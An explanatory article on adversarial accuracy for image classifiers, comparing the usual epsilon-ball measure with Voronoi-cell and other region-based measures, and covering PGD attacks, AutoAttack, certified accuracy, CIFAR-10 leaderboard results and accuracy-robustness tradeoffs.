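# Adversarial Accuracy Beyond the Epsilon-Ball: Voronoi-Based and Other Region-Based Measures of Robustness

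## What adversarial accuracy measures

Adversarial accuracy is the share of examples that a classifier still labels correctly when an adversary may move each one anywhere within an allowed region. Researchers often call it robust accuracy and use it mostly to compare image classifiers. The region nearly always consists of all points within a fixed distance, ε (epsilon), of the example. A smaller number of researchers have asked whether one distance can suit every example and have proposed regions that follow the layout of the data. One such proposal confines each example to its Voronoi cell, the set of points closer to it than to any other example.

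### Adversarial examples and distances

To a classifier, a photograph of a dog from CIFAR-10 is a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255, three colour values for each of 32 by 32 pixels. Much of the research in this field uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten classes. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed examples that a classifier labels correctly. RobustBench, the field's main public leaderboard, gives an undefended WideResNet-28-10, a common design of deep network, a clean accuracy of 94.78%. If an adversary who knows the network in full can raise or lower each of the 3,072 numbers by up to 8, the network's accuracy falls to 0.0%, even though a person would have trouble telling the altered pictures from the originals. For practically every test image, some change within that limit produces a wrong label, and the altered image is then called an adversarial example.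 This weakness has been public for more than a decade, and Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, still judge neural networks to be nowhere near as robust as human vision.

Limiting the size of a change requires a way to measure distance. Two distances are common, both computed on pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The l-infinity distance between two images is the largest difference in any single pixel value. The l2 distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The epsilon-ball around an image contains every point within ε of it. The ball is round under l2 and a cube under l-infinity, because l-infinity lets each value vary independently. The adversary in the dog example is limited to an l-infinity ball of radius 8/255, or about 0.031.

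Radii under the two distances are not directly comparable. A perturbation that uses the full 8/255 on all 3,072 numbers has an l2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the usual l2 radius of 0.5 for the same images. But an l2 budget of 0.5 permits a change of half the full range to one colour value of one pixel, which the l-infinity ball forbids. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) treats the l2 limit as the weaker threat. Its averages are consistent with this, with robust accuracy of 76.36% over 20 models under l2 and 53.44% over 98 models under l-infinity, but the comparison is rough because the two groups contain different models.

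### The general definition

Kim, Parviainen and Malde (2020), in *Measuring Adversarial Robustness Using a Voronoi-Epsilon Adversary*, write the definition so that the region stays open. Let $x$ be a data point with class $c_x$, let $f$ be the classifier and $L(x', c_x)$ its loss at a point $x'$, a number that grows as the classifier does worse. Let $R(x)$ be the adversary region, the set of points to which the adversary may move $x$. Adversarial accuracy is then

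$$a = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}\left(f(x^*) = c_x\right)\right], \qquad x^* = \underset{x' \in R(x)}{\arg\max}\; L(x', c_x).$$

Adversarial accuracy is the average score across examples. An example scores 1 if, at the point in its region where the classifier does worst, the classifier still gives the example's original label, and 0 otherwise. Formally, the average is an expectation over the distribution that produces the data, but in practice it is taken over a finite test set.

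With several classes and the usual cross-entropy loss (the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right class), the point of highest loss may be correctly classified even when other points in the region are not. Suppose that at one point the network gives the right class probability 0.3 and no other class more than 0.1, so the label is correct and the loss is about 1.2. At another point the right class gets 0.4 and a rival gets 0.6, so the label is wrong but the loss is only about 0.9. If the first point has the highest loss in the region, the formula counts this example as a success despite the error at the second. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced the leaderboard, avoids the problem by requiring the correct class at every point of the region. The formula agrees with this definition if $L$ is 0 for a right answer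 and 1 for a wrong one, which is the sensible way to read it.

Everything now depends on $R(x)$. If the region contains nothing except $x$ itself, adversarial accuracy is clean accuracy. If it is the epsilon-ball,

$$R(x) = \mathbb{B}(x,\epsilon) = \{x' : d(x,x') \le \epsilon\},$$

with the same ε for every example and $d$ the chosen distance, the result is what Kim and colleagues call standard adversarial accuracy (SAA). Enlarging a region can only give the adversary more options, so SAA never rises as ε grows, and it never exceeds clean accuracy.

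Using the same ball around every example assumes that there is a single radius within which no example changes its true class. Croce and colleagues rely on this assumption when they adopt the customary radii, which researchers chose so that the true label should stay the same throughout the ball. SAA requires the original label at every point of the ball, so a classifier gets no credit for an example if it correctly recognizes that an altered version belongs to another class. Because all examples share one radius, the example closest to another class limits the radius for the rest, even if they are much farther from other classes.

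### Nearest neighbours and Voronoi cells

The 1-NN classifier gives each input the label of its nearest data point. A small example in the plane has three data points, a cat at (0, 0), a second cat at (0, 2) and a dog at (4, 0), with l2 as the distance. A new point at (2.5, 1) is 1.8 from the dog and 2.7 from either cat, so the 1-NN classifier labels it a dog.

The Voronoi cell of a data point $x$ in a data set $X$ is the set of points closer to $x$ than to any other member of $X$:

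$$\mathrm{Vor}(x) = \{x' : d(x,x') < d(z,x') \text{ for every } z \in X,\ z \neq x\}.$$

Each rival $z$ contributes one condition, which under l2 keeps only the points on $x$'s side of the perpendicular bisector between $x$ and $z$. The cell is the set of points that meet every condition. For the first cat, the dog's condition removes everything to the right of 2 on the horizontal axis, and the second cat's removes everything above height 1. The three cells meet at (2, 1), the one point equally far from all three animals. The 1-NN classifier gives every point inside a cell the label of that cell's data point. Its decision boundary therefore runs only along the edges between a cat's cell and the dog's, since the two cats' cells have the same label.

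This classifier's clean accuracy is 100%, since every data point is its own nearest neighbour. For any ε below 2, each ball stays on its own side of the decision boundary, so SAA is also 100%. At ε = 2.1, the first cat's ball includes the point (2.05, 0), which is nearer to the dog, so the classifier fails on the first cat, and it fails on the dog in the same way. It is still correct throughout the second cat's ball, because the nearest point on the boundary, (2, 1), is about 2.24 away. SAA is therefore one third, and it drops to zero once ε passes 2.24. But when ε exceeds 2, the balls around the dog and the first cat overlap, so no classifier could be correct throughout both. Kim and colleagues' alternative, Voronoi-epsilon adversarial accuracy (VAA), cuts each ball off at the edge of its Voronoi cell.

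### Adversarial training

The same worst case that defines the measure also serves as a training target. Ordinary training picks the network parameters θ that make the average loss on the training examples small. Adversarial training first lets the adversary move each example and then minimises the loss that results:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{x' \in R(x)} L_\theta(x', c_x)\right].$$

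The inner maximization searches each region for the point with the highest loss, and the outer minimization adjusts the network to reduce the loss at that point. In practice, training alternates between perturbing a batch of training images against the current network and updating the network on the perturbed images. The formula works for any choice of $R(x)$, although almost everyone uses the epsilon-ball.

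Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so training relies on an approximate search. The usual one is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, set out for the l-infinity ball. In its simplest form it starts from the unaltered image, with a perturbation δ of zero. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which shows for each number whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. It moves every number by a fixed step α in that direction. If the result has left the ball, it goes back to the nearest point of the ball. As a formula,

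$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{Proj}_{\mathbb{B}}\big(\delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x+\delta, c_x))\big),$$

repeated for as many steps as the budget allows. Each step costs a forward and a backward pass through the network, which is why multi-step adversarial training is several times as expensive as methods that take one step.

### Attacks and certificates

Croce and colleagues note that computing adversarial accuracy exactly is NP-hard for the usual balls, even when the network has a single layer, which in effect rules out an efficient exact method. Researchers instead run an attack such as PGD and count the examples that survive it. A successful attack proves that the region contains a misclassified point, but a failed attack may have missed one. The share of survivors is therefore an upper bound on adversarial accuracy, and a stronger attack can only lower that bound.

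The number of steps an attack needs varies widely between images. Doldo and colleagues found that PGD needed a median of three steps to fool an undefended ImageNet network, though some images take thousands. They also noticed that when PGD fails, it often ends up cycling among the same few points. With a fixed step size, the cycle will repeat forever, so an evaluator who detects it can stop the search. The cycle proves that PGD will never succeed on that image from that starting point, but a different starting point or attack might.

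A certificate works from the other side. It is a mathematical proof, produced by a program called a verifier, that the label stays the same throughout the region. *Certified accuracy*, as *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) defines it, is the share of examples for which the verifier finds such a proof. Some examples are robust without the verifier being able to show it, so certified accuracy is a lower bound. Hence

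certified accuracy ≤ adversarial accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack ≤ clean accuracy.

The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack can be small. One small network on RobustBench, built for verification, has 32.24% certified accuracy and 32.64% accuracy under attack at 8/255, so its true adversarial accuracy lies between those two figures. But its clean accuracy is only 44.73%. Croce and colleagues warn that certified accuracy is often far below the true figure for networks not trained for certification, so the leaderboard reports only upper bounds.

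These upper bounds have sometimes been far too high. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) re-tested published defences, and one CIFAR-10 model's adversarial accuracy fell from a claimed 66.9% to 26.93%, while another's fell from 32.32% to 0.28%. Other claims held up almost exactly (52.81% against 52.84%), so the problem was with particular evaluations, not with the measure itself.

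### How researchers report it today

AutoAttack, the tool Croce and Hein used, is now the standard. It runs four attacks in sequence, each on the examples where the earlier ones failed. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other a loss based on the margin between the network's top scores. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses the network's outputs but not its gradients, which helps against defences that only hide the gradient. To exclude such defences, Croce and colleagues restrict the leaderboard to classifiers that have usable gradients, behave deterministically and run no optimisation while classifying. They also record any outside attack that does better than AutoAttack.

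The radius is set by convention for each data set. On CIFAR-10 the leaderboard uses 8/255 for l-infinity and 0.5 for l2, and on ImageNet it uses 4/255 for l-infinity. The CIFAR-10 l-infinity setting is the most common, and recent work still uses it. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) tests a small network trained by a fast method at this radius, using AutoAttack on the full test set, and reports 50.45% adversarial accuracy.

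The table lists selected entries from the CIFAR-10 l-infinity leaderboard at radius 8/255, as of 2 April 2026. The last column is the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved.

| Model | Clean | AutoAttack | Lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, adversarially trained (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| The same network with MeanSparse added (2024) | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
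| Ensemble with adaptive smoothing (2024) | 95.23% | 68.06% | 68.06% |
| WideResNet-34-10, adversarially trained (2018) | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| WideResNet-28-10, no defence | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The top entry, from Bartoldson and colleagues, dates from 2024, as do the newest entries on the list. It still seems to be the best. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks it first, and *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of certifiable networks, calls it the state of the art among results without a certificate. The ensemble has the highest clean accuracy on the list, 95.23%, but gives up more than five points of robustness to reach it. Both figures are well below the 99.5% that Bunzel records for the best network without a defence.

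The second row shows why the last column matters. *MeanSparse* (Amini et al., 2024) took the top network and added an operator after training that thins out its internal signals. The paper reported a record 75.28%, and Bunzel, relying only on AutoAttack, still names the resulting model as the most robust. A later attack, which replaces the operator with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, lowered its score to 73.10%, slightly below that of the network without the operator. Both networks' scores are upper bounds, so this doesn't show that the operator does harm, but it removes the evidence that the operator helps. For the same reason, differences of a point or less between leaderboard entries deserve some caution.

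Further progress at this radius looks likely to require far more computation. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their network on 300 million artificial images, using more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. According to *Lipschitz Thinking*, the scaling law they fitted levels off at around 90% robust accuracy, and closing the remaining gap would take roughly 10³⁰ operations.

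## How one fixed radius can misrank classifiers

If the shared radius does not suit the data, SAA can rank the worse of two classifiers higher. This is clearest when the radius is too large for the distance between the closest examples of different classes, but a radius small enough to avoid this causes other problems.

### When balls overlap

If two examples of different classes are at most 2ε apart, their balls share at least the midpoint. A classifier can give that point only one label, so it errs in at least one ball, and at most one of the examples can count towards SAA. If the examples are at most ε apart, each also lies inside the other's ball. A classifier that is correct throughout one ball must then mislabel the other example, which lowers its clean accuracy. Kim and colleagues conclude that the usual definition of adversarial accuracy has a built-in tradeoff, because a large enough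 ball lets the adversary use a genuine example of one class as an attack on another.

Four examples on a line are enough to reverse a ranking of classifiers. The examples are an A at 0, a B at 1, a B at 4 and an A at 9. The 1-NN classifier changes label at the midpoints 0.5 and 6.5 and has 100% clean accuracy. At ε = 1, the balls around 0 and 1 both cross the boundary at 0.5, while the balls around 4 and 9 do not reach the one at 6.5, so SAA is 50%.

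A cruder classifier labels everything below 6.5 as B and everything above it as A. It mislabels the A at 0, so its clean accuracy is 75%. It is correct throughout the other three balls, so its SAA is also 75%. No classifier could do better at this radius, because the balls around 0 and 1 overlap and their examples have different labels. A researcher who selected classifiers by SAA at ε = 1 would choose the one that mislabels a clean example.

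| Radius | SAA of the 1-NN classifier | SAA of the single switch at 6.5 |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.5 | 100% | 75% |
| between 0.5 and 2.5 | 50% | 75% |
| between 2.5 and 5.5 | 0% | 25% |
| above 5.5 | 0% | 0% |

At ε = 1 the measure is simply wrong about the disputed point. The data contain a B at 1, and SAA counts the 1-NN classifier's correct answer there as a failure on the A at 0. Between 0.5 and 1 the case is less clear, because the disputed points have no labels of their own, and clean accuracy need not suffer. At ε = 0.75, a classifier that switches at 0.1 and 6.5 labels all four examples correctly and has an SAA of 75%, against 50% for the 1-NN classifier. It gets there by giving up the A at 0, which now changes label after a move of little more than 0.1. (VAA, which stops both balls at 0.5, puts the 1-NN classifier first in all of these cases.)

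### Classes that touch

Reducing ε to less than half the separation removes the conflict, provided that there is a separation. *Proper Measure for Adversarial Robustness* (Kim and Malde, 2020) describes an artificial data set that has none, the sunset data set. It consists of a circle (the sun) resting on a straight line (the horizon). In the plane with l2 distance, the circle has radius 1 and centre (0, 1), and the line is $x_2 = 0$. Class A is every point on the circle, and class B is every point on the line. The tangent point (0, 0) lies on both, so it has to go to one class, say A.

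On the lower half of the circle, a point at horizontal distance $t$ from the tangent point is $1-\sqrt{1-t^2}$ above the line, or roughly $t^2/2$. So some points of the circle are within ε of the line, however small ε is. At ε = 0.01 they extend about 0.14 to either side of the tangent point and make up 4.5% of the circle. At ε = 0.001 they still make up 1.4%. Apart from the tangent point itself, each has a B directly below it and inside its ball, so no classifier can be both accurate and robust there. This conflict never disappears, but it shrinks with ε, and a measure that is wrong on 1% of the examples may still rank most classifiers correctly.

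The natural boundary between the two classes consists of the points equally far from both. For a point $(x_1, x_2)$ above the line and outside the circle, the distance to the line is $x_2$, and the distance to the circle is the distance to its centre minus the radius. Setting the two equal gives

$$\sqrt{x_1^2 + (x_2-1)^2} - 1 = x_2.$$

Adding 1 to both sides and squaring gives $x_1^2 + x_2^2 - 2x_2 + 1 = x_2^2 + 2x_2 + 1$. Most of the terms cancel, which leaves $x_1^2 = 4x_2$, or

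$$x_2 = \tfrac{1}{4}x_1^2.$$

This parabola runs between the sun and the horizon and meets both at the tangent point. A classifier that uses it as its boundary makes no clean errors, and Kim and Malde treat this classifier as the oracle, which is right everywhere. The oracle's SAA is nevertheless below 100% at every positive radius. They argue that a classifier would score higher on SAA if it extended one class's label across the parabola near the tangent point, but that it would then have invariance-based adversarial examples, which are inputs whose true class has changed while the prediction has not.

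### What a small radius leaves out

A finite data set always has a positive separation, unless two identical inputs have different labels, so a researcher can keep ε below half of it. In the four-point example, that means a radius below 0.5. But this limit comes only from the pair at 0 and 1. The B at 4 and the A at 9 are 5 apart, so their balls could be much larger without overlapping. Suppose a classifier switches labels at 0.5 and 8.4, instead of at 0.5 and 6.5 like the 1-NN classifier. The A at 9 now changes label after a move of little more than 0.6, compared with 2.5 for the 1-NN classifier. At ε = 0.4, both classifiers have an SAA of 100%, because the adversary cannot move any point far enough to change its predicted label.

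Kim and colleagues make the same point with two-dimensional examples, and add that a real attacker need not stay within the evaluator's radius. They cite *Breaking Certified Defenses*, in which Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2019) fooled certifiably robust classifiers with perturbations that were large in l-infinity or l2 distance but barely changed what the image showed.

Accuracy under attack can fall very steeply beyond the chosen radius. In *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2019) attacked a well-known network for MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The network had been trained against l-infinity perturbations of up to 0.3, and at 0.4 its accuracy under attack was 2.6%. A new network trained with a radius of 0.4 for 150 passes through the training data did better between 0.3 and 0.4 and somewhat worse below 0.3,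 but its accuracy still fell sharply just past 0.4.

### Rankings that change with the radius

An obvious remedy is to report accuracy at many radii, and *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) proposed plotting the whole curve. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) found that 12 of 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three machine-learning conferences of 2019 and 2020 gave results for only one radius. It also plotted the curves for several published CIFAR-10 networks attacked with PGD. The table gives these networks' accuracies under l-infinity perturbations, converted from the paper's error rates.

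| Training method | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Training on a provable bound on the loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Margin regularization with adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Margin regularization for several distances | 46% | 26% | 9% |
| Ordinary training | 40% | 1% | 0% |

Among the four networks trained for robustness, the adversarially trained one ranks first at radius 1/255 and last at 8/255. The networks do well at different radii, which a single column of the table would not show. Overlap between balls does not explain the reversal, because in the sample that Risse and colleagues measured, CIFAR-10's classes are too far apart for balls of radius 8/255 to meet. The networks are also small, with two convolutional layers each, and the best of them reaches 27% at 8/255, where the leaderboard's best now exceeds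 70%. The reversal is therefore good evidence that rankings can depend on the radius, but weak evidence that the ranking of today's strongest models does.

In principle, two classifiers can change places any number of times as the radius grows. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two disjoint finite sets of radii, there is a data distribution and a pair of classifiers for which the first classifier is more robust at every radius in one set and the second at every radius in the other. A simplified version of their construction needs only five examples. Class 0 has one example at −10.5 and two at −12.5, and class 1 has two at 11.5. One classifier switches label at −10 and the other at 10, so both have 100% clean accuracy. At small radii, the first can fail only on class 0 and the second only on class 1. At ε = 1, the first fails on one example and the second on none. At ε = 2, the first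 fails on one and the second on two. At ε = 3, the first fails on three and the second on two. More examples at suitable distances would add more reversals.

A third classifier that switches at 0 would beat both, with an SAA of 100% at every radius up to 10. Some classifier can achieve a perfect score whenever ε is less than half the separation, unlike in a reversal caused by overlap, where SAA's requirements conflict. Even without overlap, SAA can rank imperfect classifiers in an order that holds at only one radius, and a researcher then has to decide which perturbations matter.

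Even the full curve may not show an important difference between classifiers. Kim and Malde spread one class evenly from −2 to −1 and the other evenly from 1 to 2. The midpoint and wrap-around classifiers both switch label at 0, but the wrap-around classifier also gives everything below −4 the label of the right-hand class. Both have the same SAA curve, which stays at 100% up to ε = 1 and then falls in a straight line to zero at ε = 2. The region below −4 doesn't affect the curve because the adversary needs a radius greater than 2 to reach it even from −2, and by then every example has already failed at 0.

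The region's shape causes this problem as much as its size does. Giving each example its own radius would not help, because any ball around −2 that extends below −4 also extends past 0. The adversary would need a region that extends farther on one side of −2 than on the other. There are no data below −4, so calling the wrap-around classifier wrong requires an assumption. Kim and Malde assume that points there belong to the nearest class.

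Summarizing a curve by the area under it discards even more information. An edge classifier that switches at 1, at the edge of the right-hand class, fails on examples from that class at even the smallest radii. But it stays correct on the left-hand class until ε = 2, and past ε = 1.5 its SAA is higher than the midpoint classifier's. Yet Kim and Malde calculate the same area, 1.5, for all three classifiers.

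### How little of the neighbourhood the balls cover

The examples so far lie on a line or in a plane, but an image has thousands of dimensions, where the balls around a data set leave out far more. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell assume that the data of each class lie on a manifold, a smooth surface of low dimension $k$ inside a space of dimension $d$. The codimension, $d-k$, is the number of independent directions that lead off the surface. They require a robust classifier to be correct on the tube $\mathcal{M}^\epsilon$, the set of all points within ε of the manifold $\mathcal{M}$. An evaluator or a training algorithm has only a finite sample $X$, and the balls around its points form a smaller set $X^\epsilon$.

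Their Theorem 4 bounds the share of the tube's volume that the balls cover, with l2 as the distance. The balls together have at most the volume of one ball times the number of samples, which ignores any overlap. The tube has at least the $k$-dimensional volume of the manifold times the volume of a ball in the remaining $d-k$ dimensions, as long as ε is small enough that the tube does not run into itself. Dividing the first by the second gives

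$$\frac{\mathrm{vol}\,X^\epsilon}{\mathrm{vol}\,\mathcal{M}^\epsilon} \;\le\; \frac{|X|\,\mathrm{vol}_d\,\mathbb{B}_\epsilon}{\mathrm{vol}_{d-k}\,\mathbb{B}_\epsilon\;\mathrm{vol}_k\,\mathcal{M}} \;\approx\; \left(\frac{2\pi}{d-k}\right)^{k/2}\frac{\epsilon^k\,|X|}{\mathrm{vol}_k\,\mathcal{M}}.$$

For a fixed number of samples, the right-hand side goes to zero as the codimension grows.

One of their test cases puts numbers on this. It consists of two parallel square pieces of a plane, one for each class, 20 units on a side and 2 units apart. Their total area is 800. The training set is a regular grid with spacing √2, which comes to 15 × 15 points on each square and 450 in all, so that no point of either square is more than 1 from a sample. For a two-dimensional surface the ratio of the ball volumes is exactly $2\pi\epsilon^2/(d-k+2)$. In codimension 500 with ε = 1 this is 2π/502, or about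 0.0125, and the bound is

$$\frac{450}{800} \times 0.0125 \approx 0.0070.$$

The balls therefore cover at most 0.7% of the tube. In codimension 10, the same samples could cover up to 29%. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also tried denser grids, but the largest, with 6,498 points, raises the bound in codimension 500 to only about 10%. By the same formula, filling the tube would take at least about 64,000 samples.

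The reason is that in many dimensions nearly all of a tube's volume lies close to its outer surface. In codimension 500, half of the volume is more than 0.9986 from the plane. A ball of radius 1 reaches a point that far out only if the ball's centre is within 0.053 of the closest point on the plane, but neighbouring grid points are 1.41 apart.

Trained networks can do better than the 0.7% figure suggests. The theorem limits what correctness inside the balls can guarantee, but a network that is correct there may well be correct in much of the remaining volume too. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained networks on the two squares by ordinary ball-based adversarial training and tested them at the centres of the grid squares, the points farthest from any training example. Accuracy under attack, averaged over a range of radii, was 0.94 in codimension 10 and 0.87 in codimension 500. Robustness fell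 far less than coverage did, although denser sampling helped little in high codimension.

Low coverage also matters less for measurement than for training. SAA on a random sample of examples estimates the share of all examples whose balls contain no error. Like an opinion poll, this estimate can be accurate even when the sample leaves out most of the population. But a perfect score on the sample does not show that the classifier is correct throughout the tube.

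### Other tradeoffs between accuracy and robustness

Adversarially trained networks usually have lower clean accuracy than ordinary ones, and overlap between balls is only one of the proposed reasons. The overlap explanation needs no assumptions about learning, because two examples with different labels and a large enough ball produce the conflict for every possible classifier, even on the training data. Kim and colleagues cite three earlier works that argue, based on different mechanisms, that a tradeoff may be inevitable.

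*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) constructs a problem in which one input feature usually agrees with the class and is hard for the adversary to change. Many other features are each only slightly informative but together predict the class almost perfectly. A small perturbation spread across all of them reverses their combined prediction. Ignoring these features makes a classifier robust but increases its errors on unperturbed inputs. Cutting back the balls around a given set of examples would remove any overlap between the balls, but a classifier that has to label new examples would still face this trade-off.

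*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2019) illustrates its argument with a line on which the class alternates in stretches of length ε. The classifier that labels every stretch correctly has an SAA of zero, while one that gives the same answer everywhere has 50%. This is a purer case of overlap than the four-point example. The theorem in Dohmatob's *Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness* (2019) concerns data distributions that are tightly concentrated, in a technical sense. If a classifier makes any clean errors on such data, an adversary with a large enough radius can move almost every example of the affected class into the region of error. The cause here is the geometry of high-dimensional distributions, and no two examples need to be close together.

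*On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) bounds how much clean accuracy must be lost to maximize SAA at radius ε. It considers two-class problems with no restriction on the classifier's form, and compares the classifier with the highest SAA to the Bayes classifier, which has the highest clean accuracy the distribution allows. Geometric accuracy is how closely the regions that the two classifiers assign to a class agree, measured by the greatest distance from a point in either region to the other region. Within any bounded part of the space, this distance is at most a constant times √ε if the Bayes boundary may have corners, and a constant times ε if it is smooth. The two classes are almost equally likely near that boundary, so the loss of clean accuracy is smaller still, roughly proportional to the square of the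 distance.

The result supports an explanation that Morris and colleagues attribute to Nakkiran, that accuracy suffers when the permitted classifiers are too simple to be both robust and accurate. It is consistent with the four-point example because the theorem assumes that both classes have smoothly varying densities. The theorem's constant depends on those densities, so the bound is informative only when ε is small compared with the features of the boundary. If one class has an island narrower than the ball, the classifier with the highest SAA may assign the island to the other class, as the classifier with a single switch at 6.5 does with the A at 0. In that case, the highest-SAA classifier labels the island correctly only at smaller radii.

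Morris and colleagues also prove a version for finite samples, but the number of samples it requires grows as 1/ε raised to a power between 1.5 and 3 times the dimension. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, so no real data set is close to large enough.

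## Whether the failure occurs at the radii in use

Balls around examples of different classes overlap only if the examples are close together. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the distances between such examples in four image data sets. Apart from a handful of duplicated or very noisy images, they found no overlap between classes at the radii they consider typical. This finding is the strongest reply to the overlap argument, but it doesn't establish whether those radii are safe, because a perturbation can change what an image shows without bringing it near any other image in the data set.

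### How far apart the classes are

For every training and test image, Yang and colleagues computed the l-infinity distance to the nearest training image of a different class. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographed house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (a subset of ImageNet's classes). The table gives the smallest distance they found for training images and for test images in each dataset. The last column is half the smaller of the two, which is the radius at which the first two balls touch.

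| Data set | Their radius | Training to training | Test to training | Balls first touch at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (8/255) | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 (27/255) |
| SVHN | 0.031 (8/255) | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 (12/255) |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 (23/255) |

The separation is always more than 2ε, ranging from 3ε on SVHN to 36ε on Restricted ImageNet. The SVHN figure leaves out three of the 73,257 training images: two copies of one image with different labels, and one very noisy image. Restricted ImageNet has three pairs of duplicates and two noisy images. If two copies of an image have different labels, no classifier can label both correctly, even without an adversary, so a smaller radius would not help.

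The MNIST radius in the table is low. The customary value is 0.3, which *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), a benchmark for automated attacks on published defences, still uses. Balls of radius 0.3 do not meet either, since the closest training images with different labels are 0.737 apart, more than twice the radius. At 0.4, the radius of one network that Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained, the balls around that pair overlap, but no test image is close enough to a differently labelled training image for their balls to meet.

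### Why separation is enough for a perfect score

Yang and colleagues construct a classifier that is both accurate and robust whenever the separation is more than 2ε. Let $\mathcal{X}^{(i)}$ be the set of all images of class $i$, and let $r$ be half the separation. The classifier assigns a point to the class whose nearest member is closest:

$$g(x') = \underset{i}{\arg\min}\; d\big(x', \mathcal{X}^{(i)}\big).$$

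An image of class $y$ is at distance 0 from its own class and at least $2r$ from every other class. By the triangle inequality, moving the image by less than $r$ changes each of these distances by less than $r$. The image therefore stays closer to class $y$ than to any other class, and its label stays the same. If the ten classes consisted only of the CIFAR-10 images, this classifier would have an SAA of 100% up to 27/255, more than three times the usual radius.

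The proof does not show how to train the classifier, which requires the complete set of images in each class, including the ones it has to label. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that they measured particular data sets, and that the underlying distributions may contain closer pairs. They argue that such pairs must be rare because none appear in the test sets.

Networks trained for robustness still lose clean accuracy, which Yang and colleagues attribute mainly to poor generalization from training images to new ones. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had 99.8% clean accuracy on its training images and about 93% under a ten-step PGD attack. On test images, the figures were 83.5% and 43.5%. Accuracy and robustness hardly conflict on the training images, as they would if overlap caused the loss. Dropout, a standard way to improve generalization by switching off random parts of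 the network during training, raised the adversarial accuracy of their best CIFAR-10 network from 48.6% to 52.3% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged.

The tradeoff that Tsipras and colleagues constructed does not contradict this. In their problem, noise makes the two classes overlap, and the bound applies only when ε is at least the distance between the class averages of the weak features. Yang and colleagues also cite calculations that found no unavoidable error on standard data sets at typical radii. These calculations used optimal transport, which matches the examples of one class to those of another. So overlap is a sound objection to SAA in principle, but it has little or no effect on the l-infinity results that researchers usually report.

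### Perturbations that change the true class

Separation is the distance between collected images, but an adversary can choose any point between them. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann et al., 2020) defines $\varepsilon^*(x)$ as the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the true class of $x$. If ε exceeds $\varepsilon^*(x)$, a classifier that keeps the original label throughout the ball, as SAA requires, has an invariance-based adversarial example.

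On MNIST, $\varepsilon^*(x)$ can be much smaller than the distance to the nearest image of another class. Nearly all MNIST pixels are close to 0 (black) or 1 (white). Two digits of different shapes almost always have a pixel that is black in one and white in the other, so they are far apart under l-infinity. An adversary with a budget of 0.4 cannot turn a black pixel white, but can draw a missing stroke in grey at 0.4 and fade an existing one from 1 to 0.6. MNIST contains no such grey digits. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that even an infinitely large version of MNIST might not contain any, because its digits are centred, straightened and nearly black and white.

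*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) describes a simple classifier that shows how a network could ignore these changes. It first rounds every pixel to 0 or 1. A perturbation of less than 0.5 rarely changes a rounded pixel, so the classifier is highly robust under l-infinity. But a one and a perturbed version that a person reads as a four can round to the same image, and the classifier must then give them the same label.

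To measure how often altering an image changes the label people give it, Jacobsen and colleagues built an attack that does not use a classifier. It applies small rotations, shifts, shears and changes of size to training images from other classes, searches them for one close to a given MNIST test image, and moves the test image towards it. Under l-infinity, each pixel moves by up to 0.3. Under l0, which counts the altered pixels, the attack changes only some clusters of pixels, and successful examples changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. Tramèr and colleagues, largely the same team, added a radius of 0.4 and 50 test images that one of them altered by hand in a pixel editor.

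| Perturbation | Made by | Images that people relabelled |
|---|---|---|
| l0 | algorithm | 55% |
| l-infinity, 0.3 | algorithm | 21% |
| l-infinity, 0.3 | hand | 26% |
| l-infinity, 0.4 | algorithm | 37% |
| l-infinity, 0.4 | hand | 88% |

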